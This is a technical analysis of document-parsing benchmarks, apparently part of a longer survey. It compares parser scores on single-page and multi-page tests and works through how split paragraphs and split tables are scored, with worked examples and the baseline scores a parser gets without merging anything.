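Single-task tests are also common for models that take long inputs. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester plants an item in a long input and asks the model to find it or reason about it. In *MMLongBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked whether scores on these tests predict performance on other long-input tasks. (MMLongBench is a different benchmark from MMLongBench-Doc, but reuses some of its questions.) They tested 46 models on planted items, questions about long documents, summaries, questions that need retrieved passages, and image classification from hundreds of examples. Inputs ranged from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The correlations below are Spearman's, for 128,000-token inputs.

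None of the planted-item tests correlated strongly with all the other tasks. Counting planted items and reasoning about them correlated below 0.8 with several tasks. Finding a single item did better, correlating at 0.93 with answering from retrieved passages, which also depends on finding the right passage. Questions about long documents had the highest average correlation with the other tasks. They correlated at 0.88 with summaries, probably because both use page images of PDFs.

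Some of the weak correlations may come from tests that are too hard rather than from differences between skills. Guessing scores 50% on a task that requires finding several images in an album, and most models scored only slightly above that even with about 22 images. Wang and colleagues used 100 examples per dataset, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. When most models are within a few points of each other, their order is largely noise and can't predict much.

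Even 0.88 allows large exceptions. At the longest length, Ovis2-34B scored 41.6 on summaries, close to GPT-4o's 42.4, but only 23.5 on questions about long documents, where GPT-4o scored 59.2. A developer who used summary scores to predict performance on document questions would have greatly overestimated Ovis2-34B, even though the method would have worked for most models.

### Where single-task tests work well

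Single-task tests need less annotation and can concentrate on rare cases. *From Diagnosis to Correction* runs its main comparison on 1,977 tables that are difficult for several parsers. Collecting that many from full pages would mean annotating a lot of easy material around them. In OmniDocBench's cropped-table test, GOT-OCR had a TEDS of 8.5 on rotated tables and 76.3 on the rest. Only seven of the 428 tables are rotated, so raising their score to match the rest would lift the average by little more than a point. Reporting rotated tables separately makes the failure obvious, although seven tables give only a rough estimate of its size.

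Testers can also use these tests to locate the causes of errors, especially by changing one part of a system at a time. POTATR, a version of TATR for full pages, scores 0.881 on PubTables-v2's single pages with its better text recogniser and 0.965 with text taken directly from the PDF. Its score for table structure alone barely changes between the two runs (0.961 and 0.967), so most of the difference comes from misread text. Liu and colleagues instead changed the layout stage and kept the reader from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. Developers also test each stage of their own systems separately, as *MinerU2.5* (2025) does for layout and table recognition.

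Cropped tests are most useful for choosing a table reader for a pipeline whose layout model is already good, because the reader will then receive crops much like those in the test. They are less useful for end-to-end parsers, which normally receive whole pages. A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that misreads clean crops will usually misread the same tables on a page, but a high score doesn't show whether the reader will receive the tables at all. For a pipeline, a developer can measure the loss from layout errors by running the reader twice on the same pages, first with the true boxes and then with the layout model's boxes, and comparing the scores.

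## The same parsers scored on single pages and on whole documents

At least nine parsers have overall scores on both OmniDocBench v1.6 and MPDocBench-Parse. Some that score almost the same on OmniDocBench's single pages are more than 20 points apart on MPDocBench-Parse's whole documents. Page breaks explain only part of this wider gap, because the two benchmarks also use different tasks and documents, and testers may have run the models differently.

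### Building MPDocBench-Parse

Zhou and colleagues downloaded about 5,000 PDFs from the internet, using the names of 15 document types as search terms. The types include annual reports, prospectuses, exam papers, magazines, slides and handwritten documents. Annotators selected files with complex layouts and rich content, and the team then balanced the types and added some long documents. The final benchmark has 433 documents, or about 29 per type.

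For the structural annotations, the layout model PP-DocLayoutV2 predicted boxes, categories and a reading order. Ten annotators corrected these and added the links between blocks. A script searched for contradictions, such as headings whose parent links form a loop, and the reviewers then checked each document.

For the content, the team cropped every block except the figures. Qwen-VL, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and MinerU2.5 each transcribed every text block, and the team averaged 1 − NED over the three pairs of transcriptions. If the average was 0.95 or lower, a person checked the block. Otherwise, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the final text from the image and the three transcriptions. For example, if two models agree on a 40-character line and the third gets two characters wrong, the similarities are 1, 0.95 and 0.95, which average 0.967, so the line goes to Gemini. For tables and formulas, annotators corrected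 drafts by PaddleOCR-VL-1.5.

PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and MinerU2.5 therefore helped draft the answers for a test in which they later came first and second of 19. They could gain an advantage wherever annotators kept a draft's way of writing something. Any such advantage is probably small, because PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 came only sixth on formulas and seventh on tables, the two tasks for which it produced every draft. Some of the benchmark's makers also have a stake in the results because they work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, which develops the Qwen models. The two Qwen models in the original test came tenth and thirteenth.

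### Results on the eight tasks

Overall scores in Zhou and colleagues' test range from 57.01 for InternVL-3.5-38B to 80.80 for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. The best general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scores 73.98, and no general-purpose model leads on any task. The table below shows the range of scores for each task, with edit distances converted so that 100 is perfect.

| Task | Best score | Median of 19 | Lowest |
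|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 95.9 (FireRed-OCR) | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| Reading order | 91.5 (Logics-Parsing-v2) | 87.5 | 80.1 |
| Formulas | 90.0 (FireRed-OCR) | 87.0 | 80.4 |
| Tables | 85.9 (MinerU2.5) | 82.9 | 69.9 |
| Truncated text | 85.3 (PaddleOCR-VL-1.5) | 70.0 | 48.5 |
| Figures | 75.2 (PaddleOCR-VL-1.5) | 64.9 | 0 |
| Truncated tables | 88.1 (MinerU2.5) | 62.6 | 51.7 |
| Heading hierarchy | 50.8 (FireRed-OCR) | 42.3 | 26.9 |

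Of these tasks, OmniDocBench measures only the four at the top, and it leaves reading order out of its overall score. The medians for the other four are much lower, so adding these tasks to an average will lower it for almost every parser. The metrics penalise errors differently, though, so the medians don't show that a typical parser is twice as good at text as at headings.

The best parser also depends on the type of document. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 has the highest overall score for seven of the 15 types, and seven other models split the remaining eight. Each type has only about 29 documents, so some of these leads are probably luck. On books, for example, Qianfan-OCR is ahead by 0.03 points.

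The average table scores hide some complete failures. Qwen3.6-plus averages 82.99 on tables but scores 0 on tables in newspapers. FireRed-OCR and dots.ocr both score 0 on tables in magazines. According to Zhou and colleagues, newspapers and textbooks often have tables without borders, which parsers tend to miss or treat as plain text. Several models have round scores such as 50.00 on newspaper tables, so the newspapers probably contain only a few tables and these zeros barely affect the averages.

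### Figure extraction

A parser that extracts figures must locate each chart, photo or stamp so that a program can cut it out of the page. Different parsers render pages at different sizes, so Zhou and colleagues rescale all coordinates to run from 0 to 1000. They then match predicted and true boxes page by page, compute the F1 score for each document and average over documents. Because they match boxes only within a page, a low figure score is not evidence that a parser has trouble with page breaks.

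The figure task has a large effect on the ranking. FireRed-OCR scores zero on it and ranks sixteenth, but without it would average 79.2 over the other seven tasks and come second, behind PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 at 81.6. Whether the zero is fair depends on the user. It matters little to someone building a text search index, but the parser is no use for extracting charts from a research report.

Some parsers find one kind of figure and miss another. GLM-OCR scores 80.7 on charts but 2.8 on seals, the official stamps common on Chinese documents. Seals are often small and overlap with text, but PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 scores 69.6 on them. Qianfan-OCR scores 78.0 on flowcharts but only 7.6 on charts. A parser that converted charts into tables of numbers without recording a box would get a result like this, but Zhou and colleagues do not explain it. Scores for the rarest categories are only rough estimates,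 because the whole benchmark has eight molecular diagrams and 13 screenshots, compared with 350 charts.

Even when a parser finds a figure, it may draw the box in the wrong place. Zhou and colleagues found that some boxes in dots.mocr's outputs were shifted and cut off part of the figure. The model also marked decorative cover backgrounds as figures, and it performed worse on crowded pages.

### Comparison with OmniDocBench

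*Unlimited OCR Works 2*, a technical report from Baidu's ERNIE team, gives OmniDocBench v1.6 scores for seven end-to-end parsers that also have MPDocBench-Parse scores. The middle column of the table below shows each parser's average MPDocBench-Parse score across text, formulas and tables, the three tasks that make up OmniDocBench's overall score.

| Parser | OmniDocBench v1.6 | MPDocBench-Parse, same three tasks | MPDocBench-Parse, all eight tasks |
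|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited-OCR 2 | 94.02 | 90.66 | 84.59 |
| Unlimited-OCR | 93.92 | 76.84 | 61.89 |
| Qianfan-OCR | 93.90 | 87.20 | 71.57 |
| Logics-Parsing-v2 | 93.33 | 88.69 | 74.57 |
| FireRed-OCR | 93.26 | 89.17 | 69.32 |
| dots.ocr | 90.77 | 87.14 | 74.17 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 90.25 | 86.13 | 75.64 |

Without Unlimited-OCR 2, the order of the other six largely reverses between the first column and the last (Spearman's rank correlation is −0.71). Unlimited-OCR drops from first to last, swapping places with DeepSeek-OCR 2.

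These results do not establish that parsers that do well on pages do badly on documents. If the two orders were unrelated, six systems would produce a correlation of −0.71 or lower about 7% of the time. Four of the six score about 93.5 on OmniDocBench, within 0.7 points of each other, so their order there means little. The other two score about 90.5. Both finish in the top three on MPDocBench-Parse, which would happen by chance one time in five.

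The correlation also changes a lot with each system added. Unlimited-OCR 2 ranks first on both benchmarks, and including it brings the correlation to −0.07. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) gives an OmniDocBench v1.6 score of 94.93 for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, which led the original MPDocBench-Parse test, so the two benchmarks agree on that parser. Adding it and MinerU2.5, which scores 92.98 on OmniDocBench and 76.70 on MPDocBench-Parse, brings the correlation to 0.20. Nine systems are too few to tell whether the true correlation is moderately positive, zero or negative.

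However, one pair of parsers is enough to show that nearly equal page scores can accompany very different document scores. Baidu's team started Unlimited-OCR 2 from the trained weights of Unlimited-OCR, changed how the model attends to the page images, and trained it further on 2 million multi-page and 10 million single-page documents. Its score rose by 0.10 points on OmniDocBench, which tests single pages, and by 22.70 points on MPDocBench-Parse, which tests whole documents. A developer who looked only at the OmniDocBench score would have seen little reason to install the new version.

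### Splitting the gap

The difference between a parser's two overall scores has two parts:

$$O-M_8=(O-M_3)+(M_3-M_8)$$

*O* is the OmniDocBench score, *M*₃ is the average over the same three tasks in MPDocBench-Parse, and *M*₈ is the average over all eight. *O* and *M*₃ cover the same tasks on different documents. The difference between *M*₃ and *M*₈ comes from adding five tasks on the same documents.

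For FireRed-OCR, the first part is 4.1 points and the second is 19.8, so most of the gap comes from the added tasks. For Unlimited-OCR, the parts are 17.1 and 15.0 points. It also did much worse on text, formulas and tables, and its text error rose from 0.042 to 0.167. For the other five parsers in the table, the first part is between 3.4 and 6.7 points and the second is between 6.1 and 15.6.

The second part can be divided further by task:

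$$M_3-M_8=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k\ \text{added}}(M_3-s_k)$$

where *s*ₖ is the score on an added task. FireRed-OCR's missing figures contribute 89.17/8, or 11.1 of its 19.8 points. More than half of what it loses from the added tasks thus has nothing to do with the number of pages. Headings contribute 4.8 points and truncated tables 3.3. For Unlimited-OCR the largest contributions are 5.7 points from headings and 4.7 from truncated text.

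The first part can't be attributed to multi-page documents alone, because the documents differ in many other ways. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose complex layouts, while OmniDocBench v1.6 has its own subset of 296 hard pages with nested tables and dense formulas. The whole documents are also not harder in every respect, since all the parsers in the table except Unlimited-OCR had a lower reading-order error on MPDocBench-Parse than on OmniDocBench. Logics-Parsing-v2's error fell from 0.137 to 0.085, for example, while Unlimited-OCR's rose from 0.129 to 0.204.

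Unlimited-OCR is an outlier. Among the other eight parsers, including PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and MinerU2.5, the OmniDocBench score has a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average over the same three tasks and 0.36 with the overall score. Excluding the worst-fitting parser after seeing the data makes any correlation look better, and eight systems are very few. But we would expect this pattern if a page score predicted performance on the tasks it includes and was less informative about the rest.

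### How many pages the models received at once

The obvious way to run most of these parsers is to send them one page at a time and join the outputs. A model run this way never receives two pages together, so its merging score depends as much on the program that joins the outputs as on the model.

Zhou and colleagues do not state how many pages they gave the models in each call. They used the official code and default prompts for the specialised parsers, and adapted prompts from OmniDocBench and another page-level benchmark for the general-purpose models. They write that PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and MinerU2.5 merge tables using "page-level parsing outputs". This suggests that they ran the models one page at a time, but they also describe what happens "as the number of input pages increases", which could mean that the models received whole documents.

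The output limit also makes page-by-page runs likely, at least for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each call could produce at most 16,384 tokens, enough for 16 pages at the 1,024 tokens per page that *Unlimited OCR Works 2* assumes in its speed tests. If a model had written each document in one call, the limit would have cut off many of the longest ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.59 on documents of 17 or more pages, almost the same as its 77.65 on those of 9 to 12.

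If so, the test favours parsers that come with their own merging step. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 leads DeepSeek-OCR 2 by 5.2 points overall, and 2.5 of these come from truncated tables. A similar step could be added to DeepSeek-OCR 2 without changing the model, and it might recover much of those 2.5 points. Another 1.7 points come from truncated text, but that lead is due to text split within a page, and running a model page by page does not prevent it from joining such text.

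The run protocol could also explain why Unlimited-OCR is so unusual. Its makers designed it to process up to 40 pages together, and Baidu's team, not Zhou and colleagues, reported its MPDocBench-Parse score. The other five older parsers in the comparison were probably transcribing one page at a time. If Unlimited-OCR had to handle ten or twenty page images at once, the long input may account for part of its 17-point loss on the three shared tasks. Processing several pages at once does not rule out a high score, however. Unlimited-OCR 2 also does this, dividing long documents into chunks that overlap by one page, and it has the highest score on those three tasks.

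*Unlimited OCR Works 2* also gives MPDocBench-Parse results for seven newer general-purpose models, and it may have tested these under a different protocol too. The newer models score between 67 and 88 on truncated tables, while the five in the original test scored between 52 and 61. Yet six of the seven have a higher reading-order error than any of those five. Giving the models whole documents could produce this pattern, because they could then join tables but might make more mistakes in reading order. Better models tested page by page would not normally get worse at reading order. The results for four older general-purpose models match the original ones to the last digit, so the team presumably copied them. If the newer models were tested under a different protocol, part of their apparent progress over the older ones comes from that change.

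Qwen3.8-Max is the best of the newer general-purpose models at 78.30, about four points above the best such model in the original test. Kimi-K3 scores only 60.77, largely because its formula score is 41.16, less than half of what most models get. Unlimited-OCR 2 has the highest overall score in either set of results, at 84.59, but PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 scores higher on figures. PaddlePaddle has since released *PaddleOCR-VL-1.8*, so the 80.80 for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 may understate what that family of parsers can now do.

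### Whether OmniDocBench still separates parsers

The best parsers now score so close to 100 on OmniDocBench that there is little room left to distinguish them. On version 1.6, TeleOCR scores 96.91, OvisOCR2 96.47 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 96.33. A weak relationship between OmniDocBench and MPDocBench-Parse scores could therefore mean that OmniDocBench is too easy, rather than that single pages are the wrong thing to test.

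A harder single-page benchmark can help tell these explanations apart. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 pages whose overall score covers the same three tasks as OmniDocBench's. A language model writes each page as HTML, a browser renders it as an image, and the ground truth comes from the same HTML after human review. Because the content is new, parsers are less likely to have trained on it. Each page also comes in a digitally degraded version and a "Real" version, such as a photograph of a printout or a screen.

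Even on the clean images, the scores are far lower and more spread out. TeleOCR scores 87.16, OvisOCR2 81.53 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 64.46, a gap of 22.7 points between three parsers that are within 0.6 points of each other on OmniDocBench. Among the twelve parsers with scores on both benchmarks, scores range from 89.95 to 96.91 on OmniDocBench and from 55.53 to 87.16 on PureDocBench, with a rank correlation of 0.50. The top two parsers are the same on both, but PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 drops from third on OmniDocBench to tenth on PureDocBench.

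The six parsers whose order nearly reversed on MPDocBench-Parse score between 55.53 and 76.35 on PureDocBench's clean pages. These scores are 17 to 37 points below their OmniDocBench scores, compared with a drop of 4 to 17 points on the same three tasks in MPDocBench-Parse. Unfamiliar pages alone can therefore lower a score by more than the move to whole documents did. Some of the drop may be specific to PureDocBench, since pages written by a language model may look different from the documents that parsers usually train on. Image quality also matters, as scores across 58 models average 11.61 points lower on the Real versions than on the clean versions of the same pages.

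A harder single-page benchmark still leaves gaps in coverage. The six parsers also rank differently on PureDocBench and MPDocBench-Parse. DeepSeek-OCR 2 is last of the six on PureDocBench and first on MPDocBench-Parse. GLM-5.3-Flash, a general-purpose model, has the highest average of all 58 models over PureDocBench's three versions and scores 83.04 on the clean pages. It does about as well on text, formulas and tables in MPDocBench-Parse, averaging 84.8, but its overall score there is 68.02 because it gets 43.09 for figures and 39.09 for headings, which PureDocBench does not test.

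## Paragraphs cut by a page break

Suppose page 12 of a pump manual ends in the middle of a sentence. Its last line of text is "The warranty covers the pump for five years but does not cover", and below that are the footer and the page number. Page 13 begins with "damage caused by frost." A parser that transcribes one page at a time could output this:

> The warranty covers the pump for five years but does not cover
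>
> Hallam Pumps owner's manual
>
> 12
>
> damage caused by frost.

The correct output is one paragraph:

> The warranty covers the pump for five years but does not cover damage caused by frost.

Many parsers recognise footers and page numbers and leave them out. A paragraph cut by a page break still becomes two, because a blank line ends a paragraph in Markdown.

A search index with one entry per paragraph would store the two fragments separately. If a customer asks whether the warranty covers frost damage, the closest match is probably "damage caused by frost.", which does not contain the answer. The other fragment mentions five years of cover but does not mention frost. A language model that receives both could easily answer that the warranty covers frost damage. Longer index entries often keep the fragments together, but a program that cuts at the end of a paragraph where possible may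 still separate them. *MinerU-Popo* avoids this by identifying the false paragraph ends and not cutting there when it divides long sections for search.

*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests text recognition for retrieval, uses reference text that joins paragraphs split across pages, even if an image or another element separates the pieces. The reference text omits most headers and footers but keeps those with useful content, such as a data source. It also removes the hyphen from English words split at the end of a line. Without such a rule at page breaks, joining "war-" and "ranty" with a space would produce "war- ranty", which a keyword search for "warranty" would miss.

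### How the truncated-text score works

The usual text score does not penalize a parser for leaving a paragraph split. If the matching step that Ouyang and colleagues designed for OmniDocBench were given the whole pump manual without its footers, it would rejoin the two fragments and find no error. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) lists MPDocBench-Parse among the benchmarks that inherit this methodology, which would explain how a parser can get a good text score there without joining any split paragraphs.

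On single pages, scoring that forgives splits seems to have only a modest effect on rankings. Afolabi and Lee scored the text output of 16 models on OmniDocBench pages, once with this kind of merging and once with strict one-to-one matching. Switching methods reversed the order of 11.7% of model pairs, which was not statistically significant.

For truncated text, Zhou and colleagues use a separate, stricter score:

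1. Take each group of text blocks that the annotators linked as pieces of one paragraph, and join the pieces in the ground truth.
2. Match each joined paragraph with one text segment in the parser's output, using no segment twice.
3. Compute the normalized edit distance (NED) for each pair.
4. Average the distances.

Only one segment can count for each paragraph, so a parser that doesn't join the pieces gets no credit for the second one. The pump paragraph has 86 characters, and its first fragment has 62. Turning that fragment into the full paragraph takes 24 insertions, so the NED is 24/86, or 0.28, even though every character in the output is correct.

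The same calculation gives the no-merge baseline, which is the score of a parser that reads every piece perfectly and joins none. Let the paragraph have *L* characters and the matched piece a share *f* of them. The missing (1 − *f*)*L* characters all need inserting, and the full paragraph is the longer of the two strings, so

$$\mathrm{NED}=\frac{(1-f)L}{L}=1-f$$

The matching will normally pick the largest piece, so for a paragraph split in two, *f* is at least 0.5 and the baseline is at most 0.5. If the break were equally likely to fall anywhere in the paragraph, the larger piece would contain three quarters of the text on average, for a baseline of 0.25. Paragraphs split into three or more pieces raise the baseline. Anyone with the annotations can compute its exact value by scoring the largest piece of each paragraph against the whole paragraph.

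Joining the pieces may not improve the score much. If a parser joined the pump paragraph but left the footer and page number in the middle, the output would have 31 extra characters and the NED would be 31/117, or 0.26. In a 600-character paragraph, the same 31 characters would add only 0.05.

### Results within and across pages

Zhou and colleagues report the error separately for paragraphs split within a page, for example by a column break or a figure, and for those split across pages. They also report an F1 score for whether a parser joined the right blocks. The table shows seven of their 19 models. Lower errors and higher F1 scores are better.

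| Parser | Error within pages | Error across pages | Overall error | F1 within pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 0.095 | 0.286 | 0.147 | 72.9 |
| FireRed-OCR | 0.138 | 0.283 | 0.178 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.147 | 0.295 | 0.187 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 0.182 | 0.414 | 0.245 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 0.283 | 0.287 | 0.284 | 40.1 |
| MonkeyOCR-pro-3B | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.300 | none |
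| Qianfan-OCR | 0.544 | 0.288 | 0.474 | 24.5 |

Within pages, the 19 models' errors range from 0.095 to 0.588. Across pages, 13 of the models have errors between 0.283 and 0.295, and none has a lower error. We would expect this clustering if the models read most of the text correctly but never joined it across a page break, because they would all score close to the same baseline. An error of 0.29 is also about what the formula predicts for breaks at random points, plus a little for misread characters and paragraphs split into more than two pieces.

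The F1 scores support this explanation. The cross-page column is blank for every model, and in the main results table a blank means a model cannot do the task. But the models probably received one page at a time, so they may not have been able to join these paragraphs. The result is therefore better evidence about the parsers' joining steps than about whether the models could recognise a continuation when given both pages.

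For paragraphs split within a page, the error depends on more than whether the pieces are joined. Qwen3-VL-235B and DeepSeek-OCR 2 have almost the same F1, but DeepSeek-OCR 2's error is nearly twice as high. Qianfan-OCR joins some paragraphs correctly, yet its error is much higher than that of MonkeyOCR-pro-3B, which has no F1 score. Qianfan-OCR's error of 0.544 is higher than missed joins alone could produce in two-piece paragraphs, so the model probably also loses text or joins text that does not belong together.

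Only 27.2% of the split paragraphs cross a page, so a parser can fail at page breaks and still have a low overall error. A parser that handled every within-page split perfectly and never joined text across pages would have an overall error of only 0.272 × 0.286, or 0.078. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 has a lower overall error than MonkeyOCR-pro-3B, but its lead comes entirely from text split within a page. Their errors across pages are the same, so the overall error could mislead a developer choosing a parser for long reports.

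### Repairing split paragraphs

The simplest repairs use rules. The parser in *LingDT-VL-OCR* (2026) looks for text fragments at page boundaries, removes headers and footers, and joins the remaining text to the start of the next page.

*MinerU2.5-Pro* adds paragraph joining to the step that finds the regions of a page. That step already puts the regions in reading order, which normally places the pieces of a split paragraph next to each other, so the model only has to output "merge" or "no merge" for each pair of neighboring regions. The program applies these labels when it writes the Markdown, so they do not affect how the model reads the text.

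To create training examples, the developers first used sentence length, numbering and final punctuation to rule out pairs that clearly did not belong together. They then highlighted each remaining pair in red and green on the page image and asked Gemini 3 Flash whether to join the two. To save money, they sent only the first and last sentences of long paragraphs.

This method fixes paragraphs split by columns, figures or wide line spacing. But the model works on one page image at a time, so it outputs no label between the last region on page 12 and the first on page 13. *MinerU2.5-Pro* describes a separate step for joining tables across pages, but none for paragraphs.

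MinerU-Popo can also join paragraphs across pages, because it runs after a parser has processed all of them. Its input is the list of blocks in reading order, with their types, text and positions. For paragraphs, it works as follows:

1. Keep only the text blocks, and discard those that clearly are not split. Signs include a section number such as "1.1" at the start or a full stop at the end.
2. Shorten each remaining block to its first and last sentences.
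3. For each pair of neighbouring blocks, have a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters decide whether they belong to the same paragraph.
4. Join the pairs for which the answer is yes.

In the pump manual, the first fragment ends without a full stop and the second completes its sentence, so the model should join them. The filter leaves out the footer and page number if the parser labelled them correctly.

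Long documents do not fit into the model's input, so MinerU-Popo divides them into chunks that overlap by three pages. A paragraph split at the edge of one chunk then appears whole in another, and the final output includes the joins from every chunk. On MinerU-Popo's own test set, the joins have 87.8% precision and 93.8% recall. Without chunking, these fall to 84.0% and 86.6%, which suggests that the small model makes more mistakes with long inputs.

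At these rates, for every 100 real splits, MinerU-Popo repairs about 94, misses 6 and makes 13 wrong joins. A language model labelled the data, so these numbers partly measure agreement with that model. They also combine page breaks with column breaks and inserted figures, and joining across pages may be harder. The labelling instructions rule out joins after a complete sentence. If page 12 had ended with "The warranty covers the pump for five years." and the same paragraph had continued on page 13 with "It does not cover damage caused by frost.", MinerU-Popo would leave the two sentences unjoined, and its test would not count this as a miss.

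By a rough calculation, such a repair could cut PaddleOCR-VL-1.5's cross-page error from 0.286 to about 0.06, and its overall error from 0.147 to about 0.09, without any change to the parser. This assumes that MinerU-Popo would find 93.8% of the cross-page splits in the parser's output, and that the repaired paragraphs would have the parser's ordinary text error of 0.047.

Another approach is to give the model information from neighbouring pages before it writes anything. Nguyen and Loy (2026) found in *DocSEAM* that this helps the model locate passages that run across a page break.

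### Scores of newer models

Some newer models have lower errors than PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. *Unlimited OCR Works 2* reports 0.122 for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 0.100 for Unlimited-OCR 2, but does not separate splits within pages from splits across pages. A parser could reach 0.078 without joining any text across pages, so neither score proves that the model does this.

However, they probably both do. If Unlimited-OCR 2 still had an error of 0.286 across pages, its within-page error would have to be about 0.03 to give an average of 0.100, which is lower than its error of 0.052 on ordinary text. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the same calculation gives 0.06, compared with 0.081 on ordinary text. It would be odd for models to do better on split paragraphs than on text in general. Unlimited-OCR 2 also has an error of only 0.123 on MarathonDocBench, where page breaks cut through text much more often. Its developers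 trained it on multi-page documents whose page-break errors they corrected with MinerU-Popo and extra rules.

Other models do worse than if they had read the pieces correctly but left them separate. Kimi-K3 has an error of 0.551 on these split paragraphs and 0.162 on ordinary text, while the original Unlimited-OCR has errors of 0.605 and 0.167. General misreading therefore explains only part of the error on split paragraphs. Joining too much text could explain some of the rest. If an output segment contains the whole paragraph plus 1.5 times as much unrelated text, its NED is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

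### Wrong joins

The truncated-text score checks only paragraphs that were split in the original, so it doesn't penalise a parser for joining two complete, unrelated paragraphs. The ordinary text score may not fall either, because the matching step can split output paragraphs as well as merge them.

A parser could exploit this by always joining the last paragraph on a page to the first on the next. By the rough estimate given earlier, 429 of the 2,813 page boundaries in MPDocBench-Parse cut through a paragraph. Always joining would repair nearly all of them and bring the cross-page error close to zero, but it could also create up to 2,400 wrong joins, for a precision of about 15%. An F1 score that counted the wrong joins as false positives would penalize this strategy.

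Wrong joins can do more harm than missed ones. A reader who finds "damage caused by frost." on its own can tell that something is missing, but a wrong join can produce a sentence that looks complete. The risk is especially high in newspapers, where a story may break off at the bottom of page 1 and continue on page 6, while page 2 opens in the middle of a different story. Page 1 ends and page 2 begins mid-sentence, so rules based on punctuation would tend to join the two fragments, and the result might be grammatical. MinerU-Popo compares only neighbouring candidate blocks, so it could not join the two parts of the story if other candidates came between them.

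## Tables split across pages

To repair a split paragraph, a parser only has to decide whether two pieces belong together. A split table can require three more decisions after that one. Suppose that an annual report lists costs by region, and a page break cuts through the row for roof repairs. Page 8 ends with this table:

| Region | Item | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| North | Wages | 40 |
| | Rent | 10 |
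| South | Wages | 30 |
| | Repairs to | 5 |

Page 9 starts with the rest, under a repeated header:

| Region | Item | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| | warehouse roofs | |
| | Rent | 15 |

North and South are cells that span several rows, and the blank region cell on page 9 is the lower part of South. The costs add up to 100 million, but a script that adds up the table on page 8 returns 85 million because South's rent is in a different table.

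### The decisions behind a correct merge

Restoring the original table takes four decisions:

1. Whether the two tables are one. Matching columns are a good sign, but a report may also have separate cost tables for two years, with the same columns and one directly after the other.
2. Whether to remove a repeated header. If it stays, the words "Region", "Item" and "Cost (millions)" become a row of data in the middle of the table.
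3. Whether to rejoin a cell that the break cut in two. "Repairs to" and "warehouse roofs" are one label for one cost of 5 million.
4. Whether to restore a cell that spans rows. South has to cover all three of its rows, or the last 15 million belongs to no region.

The table below shows the output after each step. The TEDS scores assume that the parser reads every character correctly and outputs the blank region cell on page 9 as one empty cell spanning two rows.

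| Output | Total cost | Cost for South | TEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 8 table alone | 85 | 35 | 81 |
| Both tables stacked | 100 | 35 | 70 |
| Repeated header removed | 100 | 35 | 80 |
| Cut label rejoined | 100 | 35 | 92 |
| South cell restored | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The correct table has 24 nodes. The page 8 table is missing the three nodes of the last row, which adds 3 to the edit distance. Its South cell spans two rows instead of three, which adds 1, and its cut-off label is missing 16 of 26 characters, which adds 0.62. TEDS is therefore 1 − 4.62/24, or 81 out of 100.

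Stacking the tables corrects the total but lowers the score to 70, because the repeated header and the stray "warehouse roofs" row add eight nodes. So TEDS here ranks an output with the wrong total above one with the right total. The output that scores 92 understates the costs for South by 15 million.

### The score of a parser that never merges

Zhou and colleagues score truncated tables in the same way as truncated text, but with TEDS instead of edit distance. A parser that reads every piece perfectly and joins none therefore still gets partial credit. Let the full table have |*T*| nodes, and let the matched piece contain a share *f* of them. The missing (1 − *f*)|*T*| nodes each cost 1 to insert, so

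$$\mathrm{TEDS}=1-\frac{(1-f)\,|T|}{|T|}=f$$

The actual score is slightly lower than the share of nodes present if the page break damages cells. The table on page 8 has 21 of the 24 nodes, or 87.5%, but scores 81.

In a rough model for estimating the typical size of *f*, a table starts at a random height on its first page, ends at a random height on its last page and fills any pages in between. If the rows are equally tall, the largest piece of a two-page table contains on average 69% (ln 2) of its rows. The averages for three-page and four-page tables are 52% and 34%.

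These predictions are close to the actual scores of the 17 parsers in the original MPDocBench-Parse test that do not merge tables across pages:

| Pages per table | Predicted no-merge score | Median of 17 parsers | PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | MinerU2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 65.53 | 83.88 | 91.95 |
| 3 | 52 | 50.90 | 93.00 | 84.76 |
| 4 | 34 | 32.06 | 96.92 | 96.35 |

Most of the 17 parsers score about 67, 51 and 32. Their overall scores on truncated tables range from 51.69 to 64.67, with a median of 62.41. A parser can therefore score 62 without merging any tables, although readers may take that score to mean that it handles more than half of them.

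Nguyen and Loy report that DocSEAM, their method for sharing information between neighbouring pages, raised this score from 55.8 to 62.9, and they attribute the gain to better cross-page parsing. But 62.9 is almost exactly the median for parsers that never merge across pages, so the model may only have become better at reading the part of a table on each page. A separate score for two-page tables would help show which explanation is right, because joining those tables should raise it well above 69.

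The baseline score for leaving a split table unmerged also depends on the metric. GriTS, the grid-based metric in *PubTables-v2*, divides by the combined size of the predicted and reference tables. A perfectly extracted half, scored against the full table, gets 67 on GriTS and 50 on TEDS.

All these results rest on few tables. MPDocBench-Parse has only 118 links between table pieces, and the reported averages imply that these links form 99 tables: 8 split within a page, 75 across two pages, 13 across three and 3 across four. These counts add up to exactly 118 links, and using them to weight the scores by page count reproduces the overall scores. Merging one more two-page table perfectly would add only about a third of a point to the truncated-table score, but the four-page scores depend on three tables.

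### Bad merges with high scores

In the cost table, stacking the pieces lowered the score because only one complete row lay beyond the break. Stacking has the opposite effect on a long table. A three-column table with a header and 40 rows has 167 nodes, and if it is split in the middle, the first half alone scores 52. Stacking the halves without removing the repeated header adds four nodes, for a TEDS of 1 − 4/171, or 98. The score nearly doubles even though a program reading the numbers may fail at the extra header.

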